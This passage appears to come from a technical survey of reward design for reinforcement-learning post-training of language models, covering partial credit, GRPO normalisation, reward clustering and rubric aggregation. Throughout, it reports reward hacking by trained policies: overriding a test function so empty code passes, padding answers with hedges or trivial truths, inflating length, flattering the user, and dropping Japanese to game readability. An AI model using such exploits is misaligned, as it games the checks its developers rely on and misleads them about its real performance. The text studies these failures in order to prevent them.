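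The remedy, VeRPO, gives more weight to tests that few rollouts pass and less to tests that have many others of similar difficulty, so that many easy tests can't outweigh a few hard ones. It also keeps a separate reward for passing the whole suite. Ties were below 25% for most of training. On the hardest benchmark, a set of competitive programming problems, a model that could revise its code over several turns had a success rate of 40.4% with VeRPO, compared with 31.6% with GRPO and a binary reward. VeRPO without partial credit still reached 34.7%, so partial credit accounts for only some of the gain.

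Partial credit seems most useful when the policy starts with almost no correct answers. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used per-test rewards for the first 100 steps and then switched to a binary reward. On a synthetic programming task with a very low initial solve rate, the model learned faster and more steadily than it did with a binary reward throughout. Li, Liu and colleagues tried a similar switch after 256 of 768 steps and got about the same final performance as with the binary reward alone, but their model could already solve many of the problems.

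A model can also improve its partial score without reaching the goal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model had to reproduce an exact string and the reward was based on how many edits separated its answer from the target. One model ended up producing the exact string less often than with a binary reward, probably because a close approximation already earned most of the reward. Another model, which began at a heavy disadvantage, reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever producing an exact match.

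*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) found that a binary reward beat a continuous one on school arithmetic. A four-billion-parameter model reached 40% accuracy with the binary reward and 28% with the continuous one. It reached 33% with each of two hybrids that shifted gradually from one kind of reward to the other during training.

The continuous reward in this experiment gave credit for numerical closeness, text that was predictable to the model, longer reasoning with more step words and mathematical symbols, and agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. The model soon scored well on the easier components, such as predictability, while correctness barely improved. Even the closeness component is questionable for arithmetic, because a ten-percent error may come from entirely wrong reasoning. One of its terms, e^(−relative error), gives 0.90 to an answer of 44 when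 the correct answer is 40.

The experiment was also small, with one run per reward, four rollouts per prompt and 100 test problems. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way from sampling alone. The result is a useful warning about vague quality scores, but it is weak evidence against partial credit in general.

### Whether honest reward displaces exploits

The premise about gaming has a plausible mechanism. When some attempts pass by solving the task and others pass by using an exploit, the correct solutions lower the exploit's advantage and are reinforced just as much. The policy therefore has a good chance of becoming competent before the exploit spreads.

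Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by changing the difficulty of the problems. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, so even an empty function earns full marks.

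The experiments used three training sets of 992 problems each, on which the model's initial success rates were 20%, 38% and 49%, and each experiment was run with ten random seeds. A run counted as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if its answers had degenerated. Without monitoring, every run on the hardest set hacked, compared with 60% on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems prevented some hacking as well as delaying it.

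With ten runs per set, the difference between ten hacking runs and six is not conclusive on its own (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). The statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger, and runs that used exploit detectors showed the same trend. Results from the paper's other tasks were less consistent. Easier questions strengthened the effect of a detector in a medical-advice task but slightly weakened the effect of one of the two detectors in a biography-writing task.

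These experiments support the idea that honest success can compete with an exploit. They don't test continuous scores, because the coding reward for correctness was binary throughout and only the problems changed.

In an appendix to the same paper, Wong and colleagues did test partial credit. They kept the coding task and its loophole, but replaced the all-or-nothing 3 points with 3 × (tests passed / total tests). They compared the two rewards both with and without measures against hacking. With partial credit, the first exploit appeared no later than with the all-or-nothing reward. Hacking then took slightly longer to take over, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the amount of hacking was nearly the same, and the partial-credit runs performed slightly better.

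The way advantages are calculated suggests why the effect was so small. In a group with one exploit that scores 1 and fifteen honest attempts that fail, a binary score gives the exploit an advantage of 3.9. If partial credit gives five of the failures 0, five 0.4 and five 0.8, the exploit's advantage drops to 1.6, while the best honest attempts get about 1.0. This matches the lower average advantage that Wong and colleagues measured for the first 50 exploits in each run. But the exploit still has the highest score in the group, so the update still reinforces it most. Partial credit can narrow the exploit's lead but can't remove it, because an incomplete solution scores less than full marks. On easier problems, the model also produces complete solutions, which score as much as the exploit.

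The continuous reward also introduced a rare failure. In two runs, one of them on a version of the task without the loophole, the answers suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit. The researchers think training reinforced some long, useless answers because they scored better relative to their groups than partly correct ones did. With the binary reward, they saw this only when a detector was also in use.

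Partial credit can even hide a decline that a stricter score would show. Verma trained a search agent with F1 as the reward, and its F1 score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The evidence that continuous scores speed up learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they resist gaming. If the attempts in most groups get the same score, a developer has a good reason to add partial credit, provided the new score ranks failed attempts sensibly. If a loophole gives full marks, the better-supported step is to include problems that the policy can already solve fairly often.

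## When a finer score is easier to game

A continuous score rarely gives two equally good answers the same number. Which one ranks higher then depends on something other than quality, such as length, tone, a favoured phrase or chance. If the policy can control that feature, it will learn to produce more of it during training. This is the main objection to continuous scores. A pass-or-fail grader can wrongly pass an answer, but it gives all passing answers the same score.

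### A hundredth can count as much as a pass

Suppose a model grader gives four rollouts 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00433, so GRPO gives the last rollout an advantage of 0.0075 / 0.00433, or about 1.73, and each of the others −0.58. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as the difference between failing and passing. The small constant that prevents division by zero hardly changes this, since a constant of 0.0001 only lowers the 1.73 to 1.69.

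If the extra hundredth is random, its effects partly cancel over many groups, but they still add noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the squared error in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower bound that grows as the prompt's reward variance shrinks. For the same amount of noise, if the variance is 100 times smaller, the bound is 100 times larger. If the extra hundredth always goes to the longer answer, its effects don't cancel, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

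Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that dividing by the standard deviation can affect fractional scores much more than binary ones. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using the suggestions that people had posted in reply to the same requests on Reddit. One possible reward for a title is the share of those people who named it. In the paper's worst case, 40 people replied and only one list in a group contains a title that any of them named. That list gets the same advantage whether one person named the title or all 40 did. With binary rewards and groups of eight, the division can change the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. One run with the fractional reward diverged, but a different model, trained with a control on list length, did about as well with the fractional reward as with a binary one.

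The same division by the standard deviation can inflate a small bonus. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned a small bonus for predicting their next observation. When the main reward hardly varied, this bonus dominated the advantage. Reducing the bonus's weight doesn't help then, because the weight multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels out.

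Verma explains a common fix, which is to leave out the division by the standard deviation and use the reward minus the group mean. The 0.81 then has an advantage of 0.0075 and the lone pass has 0.75. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO differs from two popular variants mainly in how it treats the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested the fix on a forecasting model, using two continuous scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the division, both measures of forecast quality got steadily worse, mostly because the model's probabilities became too extreme. The model picked the most likely outcome about as accurately with the division as without it.

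Leaving out the division makes small differences count for less, but a systematic bias toward longer answers would still push the policy in the same direction at every step. Leaving it out also shrinks the update from a rare success. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is 0.94 instead of 3.9.

### Scoring equally good answers equally

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that the usual tests of a reward model miss this problem. Most benchmarks present a better answer and a worse one and check which scores higher, and the best models agree with human labels on 94% of one such benchmark. These tests say little about whether equally good answers get equal scores. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties, treating any gap of up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

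discriminative ability = P(a scores more than ε above b, given that a is better)

specificity = P(a and b score within ε of each other, given that they are equally good)

A model with low specificity is oversensitive. The paper's example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes doubles as well as singles. The table shows scores from Skywork V1, a widely used reward model.

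| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Cabal and Farah won the same title as partners, but their scores differ by 3.9, and Farah ranks below a player who didn't win. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on the full set of six correct and two wrong answers was 83.3%, and its specificity was only 25%.

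If the four rollouts in a group answered Djokovic, Strýcová, Cabal and Farah, GRPO would give them advantages of about +1.01, +0.96, −0.74 and −1.23, and the policy would learn to avoid two correct answers. An accurate binary grader would pass all four and, correctly, cause no update. As the previous section explained, Razin and colleagues found that higher reward variance speeds up learning. Viswanathan and colleagues add that variance between good and bad answers helps, while variance among equally good ones teaches the policy something irrelevant.

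They also show that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still be oversensitive. In their mathematical model, quality comes in whole steps, and each score is the quality plus an error that is equally likely to take any value up to half a step in either direction, so the error never reverses the order of a better and a worse answer. The error depends on features of the answer, though, so the policy can learn to increase it during training.

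With the tolerance ε measured in quality steps, and comparing answers one step apart, the two properties are

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

With no tolerance, the model has perfect discriminative ability but zero specificity, so their average is 1/2. A wider tolerance recognises more ties but begins to miss real differences. The highest average is 5/6, reached at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. If quality has just two levels, however, a cutoff halfway between them gives a perfect score of 1 on both measures.

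This proves that a good cutoff exists, but it doesn't prove that a designer can find it. The assumption that errors never reverse the order also fails in the Wimbledon example. With bell-shaped errors, which can reverse the order, the cutoff still gives a better average than the raw score, but the guaranteed improvement is much smaller. For a noisy reward model, the guarantee can be as little as about 0.01, and it approaches zero as the reward model becomes more accurate.

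### Grouping scores into clusters

To find the levels in practice, Viswanathan and colleagues developed a method called reward clustering. It works with an existing reward model and requires no further training of that model. For each group of answers to a prompt, it follows four steps:

1. Score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal connections each time. The spread of the four scores gives a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty.
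2. For every pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ, given that uncertainty.
3. Merge answers into clusters, starting with the closest, as long as every pair within a cluster has more than a chosen probability of being that close.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and replace each answer's score with the rank of its cluster.

Because step 3 checks every pair, a chain of small differences can't put the best and worst answers in the same level. The number of levels can vary between prompts.

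For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and the required probability to 0.8. Suppose the group contains Djokovic, Hsieh, Cabal and Sock, and each score has an uncertainty of 1. Djokovic's and Hsieh's scores differ by 6.9 points and have about a 99% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so the two form one cluster. Cabal and Sock form the other. Clustering removes the unimportant difference between Djokovic and Hsieh, but it also gives Cabal, who won, the same reward as Sock, who didn't. It can't correct a reward model that gives a right answer and a wrong one similar scores.

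The same trade-off appeared in tests of four reward models on a benchmark of questions with several correct answers. Each cell gives the result before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% |

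The average of the two measures rose for every model, but the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, fell sharply, from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1. Converting the scores to pass or fail at the group's median gave a worse average than leaving them unchanged, because the median often falls between equally good answers. Averaging four scores for each answer didn't help either, which suggests much of the oversensitivity was systematic rather than random.

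### Training with coarser scores

To test whether clustering reduces gaming, Viswanathan and colleagues trained two reward models to have a known flaw. Most of the training pairs taught the models to prefer answers that followed the instructions. In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one model and 20% for the other.

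When the researchers trained policies on the raw scores, correctness rose at first and then declined. With the 20% mixture, the policies filled their answers with hedging words. One answer to a riddle began as "most likely a Casino" and by step 112 had "possibly" in every part. With the 10% mixture, correctness still fell, although the hedging was less obvious. Clustering allowed some hedging but preserved correctness with both mixtures. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture.

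This is direct evidence that coarser scores can reduce gaming, because the researchers knew the flaw and measured correctness separately. But the setting suited the method, since hedging was designed to have only a small effect on the reward. An exploit that changes the score more than a real difference in quality does would get its own cluster.

A broader comparison used the four publicly available reward models, two strengths of KL penalty (which discourages the policy from drifting far from the original model) and three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model three times in each setting. Clustering raised the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14.

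One standard deviation across three runs is a lenient test for an improvement, and the wide spread between runs can also hide harm. In one setting with Skywork V2, the average score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with clustering because one run collapsed, but the spread was so large that the drop did not count as significant. Some runs on raw scores collapsed in the same way. Some of the improvements only limited the damage from training. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, the mathematics score was 47.2% before training, 39.5% after training on raw rewards, and 45.9% after training with clustering.

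All the experiments used one base model and one training method, and the researchers chose the clustering settings using just 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering increased training time by about 15%. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that it could slow learning, though they didn't measure this separately. When all the answers in a group fall into one cluster, the policy learns nothing from them. That is harmless if the answers are equally good, but wasteful if the clustering has grouped answers that differ in quality.

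#### Checking facts with a binary reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares a binary and a continuous reward for factual accuracy. The binary reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), uses a language model to check the answer against relevant passages from web pages. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, splits the answer into claims and scores it by the share that the retrieved documents support.

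They trained two Qwen3 models with each reward. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of false claims for long answers and the share of questions answered incorrectly for short ones. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Model and measure | Before training | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: hallucination, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
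| 8B: hallucination, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| 8B: AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 4B: hallucination, long answers | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| 4B: hallucination, short answers | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
| 4B: AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

Models trained with VeriScore became more accurate, but they also learned to raise their scores by adding irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.90. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the error, whereas Binary RAR gives both versions 0. On biographies, training with Binary RAR reduced the number of claims the larger model made from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

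The two rewards differ in more than their number of levels. Binary RAR checks the whole answer for contradictions, while VeriScore checks each claim for support. Binary RAR also gives full reward for saying "I don't know", which probably explains much of its lead on short answers. Chen and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff of 0.5 didn't prevent the loss of general quality, so two levels alone were not enough. But when they kept Binary RAR's checking model and had it rate answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checking model's preference for certain styles. This second test is more direct evidence against the finer scale because the checking model stayed the same.

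A policy can also game binary RAR by saying almost nothing, because such an answer contains no errors. With a weak KL penalty, the policy began to give very short, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this.

#### Judging conversations against a reference

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy, a task with no single correct answer. One of their reward models, WorldPM, estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. They tested this probability as a continuous reward against a binary reward that recorded only whether the reply was judged better. The binary reward performed better and delayed reward hacking, although they don't say by how many training samples.

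With WorldPM, the policy typically exploited the reward by making replies longer until they reached the length limit. A binary reward may slow this. If extra length raises the probability of being better from 0.80 to 0.95, the continuous reward rises too, but the binary reward is already 1. A policy can still use length to pass the cutoff, which may be why the binary reward only delayed the hacking.

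Zhang and colleagues also found that comparing replies with a reference, instead of scoring them alone, delayed hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000. Training was stable with another reward model, which reasoned in text before giving a binary verdict, even though WorldPM had been more accurate (98.0% against 93.3%) on a test set from the same source as its training data. The two reward models were of different kinds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binary scoring.

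### What pass or fail hides

A binary score can also hide changes that a developer would want to see. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.60 and two answers score 0.50 and 0.70. If training moves both scores twice as far from the cutoff, they become 0.40 and 0.80, but the verdicts are still fail and pass, so no analysis of the verdicts can detect the change. With a third grade, "partly met", for scores from 0.45 to 0.60, the first answer would drop from "partly met" to "not met".

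Cole proves that, if the hidden scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two fixed cutoffs, which give three grades, are enough to reveal any such stretching or squeezing. To test this on real grading data, Cole had a language model judge mathematics and science answers from two benchmarks on seven criteria, then constructed a stretch for each criterion on each benchmark. All 14 stretches were invisible in the pass-or-fail verdicts but visible with three grades. With 1,024 answers and a stretch of 1.5 times, a statistical test would detect each one at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case, because the test knew the exact distributions before and after the change.

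These results are more about monitoring than training incentives. Under a binary reward, a change that never crosses the cutoff adds no reward, so training does not directly favour it. Cole constructed the stretches, and several searches of real training data found no exploit perfectly hidden in this way. In practice, the concern is that failing answers could get worse without changing the reward.

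A third grade doesn't reveal every kind of gaming. If a confident or flattering style raises the scores on all criteria in the same proportions as real improvement would, the grades look the same. Cole constructed two policies with identical grade patterns whose predicted accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points. Even a continuous score wouldn't distinguish them, so detecting this kind of gaming requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers or an independent judge.

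Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and rewarding them as 0, 0.5 and 1. More grades would reveal some changes that three miss, but they would also add cutoffs that must stay fixed. The judge's cutoffs had already drifted in these experiments. Some grades may also be too rare to measure well, since the middle grade made up only 7% of the ratings on one criterion.

### How many levels to use

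These findings are compatible with the rule that a score should have as many levels as the grader can reliably tell apart. If the grader can recognise a partly correct answer, a two-level score discards that information. But a score with a hundred levels is easier to game when the grader can reliably distinguish only four.

The score range in a grader's prompt doesn't determine how many levels the grader can distinguish. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people and six language models to rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied by task. The study allowed fractional scores on every scale, so it compared ranges rather than numbers of levels and doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven. The results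 are a reason to test a scale before using it.

A developer can use two checks to estimate how many score levels are usable. First, they can grade the same answers several times to see how much the scores vary by chance. Second, they can grade pairs of answers that experts consider equally good but that differ in length, tone or formatting. The second check matters more for gaming, because a grader can consistently give longer answers higher scores. Suppose most scores fall between 40 and 90, regrading moves a score by up to 4 points, and padding moves it by up to 12. Padding alone could explain any gap smaller than about 12 points, so the 50-point range supports about four levels.

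A score can also be exact without being a reliable measure of quality. Counting the unit tests a program passes gives the same result every time, but Li, Liu and colleagues found that a program with an unworkable approach can pass more tests than one that is almost correct. Score levels based on tests should therefore mark real progress, such as handling a whole category of inputs, instead of counting each test.

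The position of the cutoffs matters as well as their number. A cutoff at 0.805 would turn scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 into 0, 0, 0 and 1, with the same advantages as before. Having fewer cutoffs makes such splits less common. Reward clustering also splits similar scores less often because it merges nearby scores within each group, although its threshold can still separate similar answers.

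Merging levels produces more ties, but a few levels are often enough to avoid most of them, as in the earlier example of half marks on a hard prompt. A developer could still log the raw score and the three-grade verdicts for monitoring while training the policy on fewer levels.

Fewer scoring levels help mainly against exploits that earn a few undeserved points, such as padding or hedging. They do little against exploits that earn the top score on any scale, such as replacing the function that runs the tests.

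## Combining several criteria into one reward

A grader that scores several criteria separately can limit what an exploit earns, because fooling one check brings in only that check's share of the reward. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted average:

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is the score on criterion i, usually from 0 to 1, w_i is that criterion's weight, and Σ means a sum over all criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria.

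Designers like this formula because it gives partial credit and no single check decides the whole reward. They can also log each score to see which one is rising, but this helps only if someone checks the logs. In AWS's run with clarifying questions, the correctness score had stopped varying while the overall curves looked healthy.

### The exchange rates in a weighted sum

A weighted sum also determines how much a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. In OpenAI's name-and-email example, an answer with a perfect name and an invented email address still earns 0.5, although it is useless to anyone who wants to email the person.

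Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer technical questions with the reward

R = 0.5 × correct + 0.3 × detail + 0.2 × format

An honest attempt is correct 20% of the time, scores 0.4 for detail and always has the right format. The policy can also pad its answers with plausible specifics, which raises the detail score to 1 but leaves it correct only 5% of the time. The average rewards are

honest: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.42

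padded: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.525

Training therefore favours padding. Even padded answers that were never correct would average 0.5. Giving correctness more weight would eventually let the honest attempt outscore the padded one, but correctness would need about 71% of the total weight if detail and format kept their 3:2 ratio.

Equal weights make it easier for a response to offset a failure on an important criterion by meeting minor ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer outscores a right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

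One remedy is to make correctness a gate, so that an answer receives the same sum only if it is correct. If correct and incorrect answers are equally detailed and well formatted, the honest attempt now averages 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164 and the padded one 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the honest attempt again scores higher. But every incorrect answer scores zero, which brings back the ties that partial credit was meant to avoid.

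### Other aggregation rules

OpenAI's format for combining graders allows multiplication, minimum and maximum as well as addition, so a developer can write many other rules. The table applies seven of them to the honest and padded attempts. The penalty row assumes a detection rule that flags every padded answer and no honest ones.

| Rule | Honest | Padded | Exploit it discourages | Weakness it brings |
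|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.42 | 0.525 | Fooling one minor check | Easy criteria make up for a missed important one |
| Product of the three scores | 0.08 | 0.05 | Neglecting any criterion | One mistaken zero wipes out the reward |
| Minimum of the three scores | 0.08 | 0.05 | Piling up points on easy criteria | A fault in the lowest-scoring check decides everything |
| Gate: the sum, if correct | 0.164 | 0.05 | Collecting side points with wrong answers | Wrong answers tie, and fooling the gate unlocks all the points |
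| Ordered priorities: correct + 0.01 × detail | 0.204 | 0.06 | Trading correctness for detail | Detail decides the ranking when every answer fails |
| Penalty: the sum, minus 0.2 if flagged | 0.42 | 0.325 | The flagged behaviour | Variants that escape the flag still pay |
| Diminishing returns: full credit for detail at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.525 | Overdoing one criterion | Thin coverage of many criteria pays well |

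Multiplying the scores still lets the policy trade correctness for detail. Padding raises the detail score by a factor of 2.5, so under the product rule it would increase the average reward if the policy stayed correct more than 8% of the time. The gate is stricter in this case, with a threshold of 16.4%.

Products, minimums and gates also depend heavily on accurate checks. If a model grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer passes every check on a ten-criterion rubric only about 60% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same errors reduce its reward by 5% on average.

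Ordered priorities interact badly with GRPO. On hard prompts, many groups contain no correct answer, so their rollouts differ only in how detailed they are. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these differences count as much as differences in correctness, which teaches the policy to pad its answers. Leaving out the division weakens this effect.

A penalty is only as effective as its detection rule. If the rule in the table caught half of the padded answers, padding would average 0.425 and be slightly ahead again. The form of the penalty also matters. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each undesirable property that an answer avoids, so with two desirable properties and one undesirable one, all equally weighted, a blank answer would earn a third of the reward. Starting from zero and subtracting points for undesirable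 properties avoids this, but it can't penalize an answer that already has the lowest possible score.

Giving the detail score diminishing returns works only if the curve flattens sharply enough. Capping the score at 0.4 puts the honest attempt ahead, whereas taking its square root narrows the gap but still leaves the honest attempt behind, at 0.49 against 0.525. The cap also removes any reward for useful detail beyond that level, so the designer has to know how much detail is enough.

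### Explicit and holistic scoring

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares combining criteria in a weighted sum with letting the grader combine them. A language model wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with 7.5 criteria on average. In explicit aggregation, a model grader checks each criterion separately and a formula computes the weighted sum of the results. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

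Their explicit weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Meeting one important and one optional criterion therefore exactly offsets missing an essential one.

Holistic scoring gave the best results overall. Compared with a grader that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it gave a seven-billion-parameter model relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

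A further experiment on HealthBench suggests that the rubric and the reference answer both contributed to the gain. The model scored 23.9% after training with neither, 31.7% with a reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on one. The importance labels contributed little, since the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% with the labels removed. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so the minor criteria helped somewhat.

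These results are better evidence about learning than about reward hacking. HealthBench also scores answers against a checklist, and the same language model graded answers in training and in the main evaluation. A policy that had learned to satisfy easy criteria could score well in both. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, but it provides little evidence about how the model writes.

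*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two questions by training a four-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and grading it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage set contains detailed checklists like those rewarded in training. The appropriateness set contains criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

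| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing bundles | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, scored holistically | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten bundles with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. A language model graded both measures, but a second judge from another company ranked the methods almost identically.

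The bundles follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating, and deciding what to do next. An answer gets a bundle's weight only if it meets every criterion in the bundle. If a bundle has three equally weighted criteria, meeting one adds a third of the bundle's weight under a plain sum. Under the all-or-nothing rule, meeting one adds on average 1% of that weight if the policy independently meets each of the other two 10% of the time, and 81% if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The policy therefore gains almost nothing from meeting isolated easy criteria and much more from completing a stage.

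The paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each bundle as one description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the bundle's credit. A version with four levels of credit per bundle did about as well (36.3), so strictness was not essential. None of the better rules scored each criterion alone and added up the results. Putting every criterion into a single bundle gave similar appropriateness, but the rollouts then tied in about two thirds of the groups.

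Changing the rule for combining criteria recovered only part of the loss, and the untrained model remained well ahead on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its bundles, so it rewards longer answers. The effect varied by subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss, but in writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the ordinary weighted sum.

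A developer can look for bad trade-offs between criteria before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With the all-or-nothing bundles, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3. Harmless paraphrases moved the scores by about one point, which is a rough estimate of the noise.

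### Vetoes and saturation

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes several non-linear rules for combining criteria. A veto cancels the whole reward if an answer fails a critical check. One such check looks for answers that open by praising the user's question or that praise themselves, both of which the policy had done to raise its scores. A saturation rule gives less extra reward for improving on a criterion that the answer already satisfies well. Other rules handle interactions between criteria and enlarge differences among the best answers.

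Using more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples, they raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following from 65.3 to 70.5. They report that the check for praise prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. The benchmark gains were measured for the whole system, so they don't show how much the veto or the saturation rule contributed.

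Some criteria also conflicted. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points each. Huang and colleagues therefore trained on instruction following first and creative tasks afterwards, which sets priorities by training order instead of by weights.

Later designs often reserve the veto for specific faults and keep partial credit for everything else. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the result of each anti-hacking check, so a single failure makes the reward zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, gives weighted credit for desirable qualities and cancels it if the answer has a confirmed pitfall. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is more selective. It records which criteria depend on others and, before adding up the scores, reduces the credit for any step whose prerequisite the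 answer missed.

All these rules depend on the individual scores being right. A policy can fool a model grader on a single criterion, as happened with the detail score in Wong and colleagues' biography task, and a better formula for combining the scores does not correct the wrong one.

### Nominal and effective weights

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much its score varies. A criterion with a weight of 0.7 and scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the spread of the reward. A second criterion with a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 contributes 0.12, more than three times as much.

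*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between a criterion and GRPO's advantage equals the standard deviation of that criterion's weighted score divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.035² + 0.12²) = 0.125, so the correlations are 0.28 for the criterion with the larger weight and 0.96 for the other. The policy would learn almost entirely from the criterion that the designer considered minor.

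In an experiment on translation from English into Japanese, the reward added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, and the readability score varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one case it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

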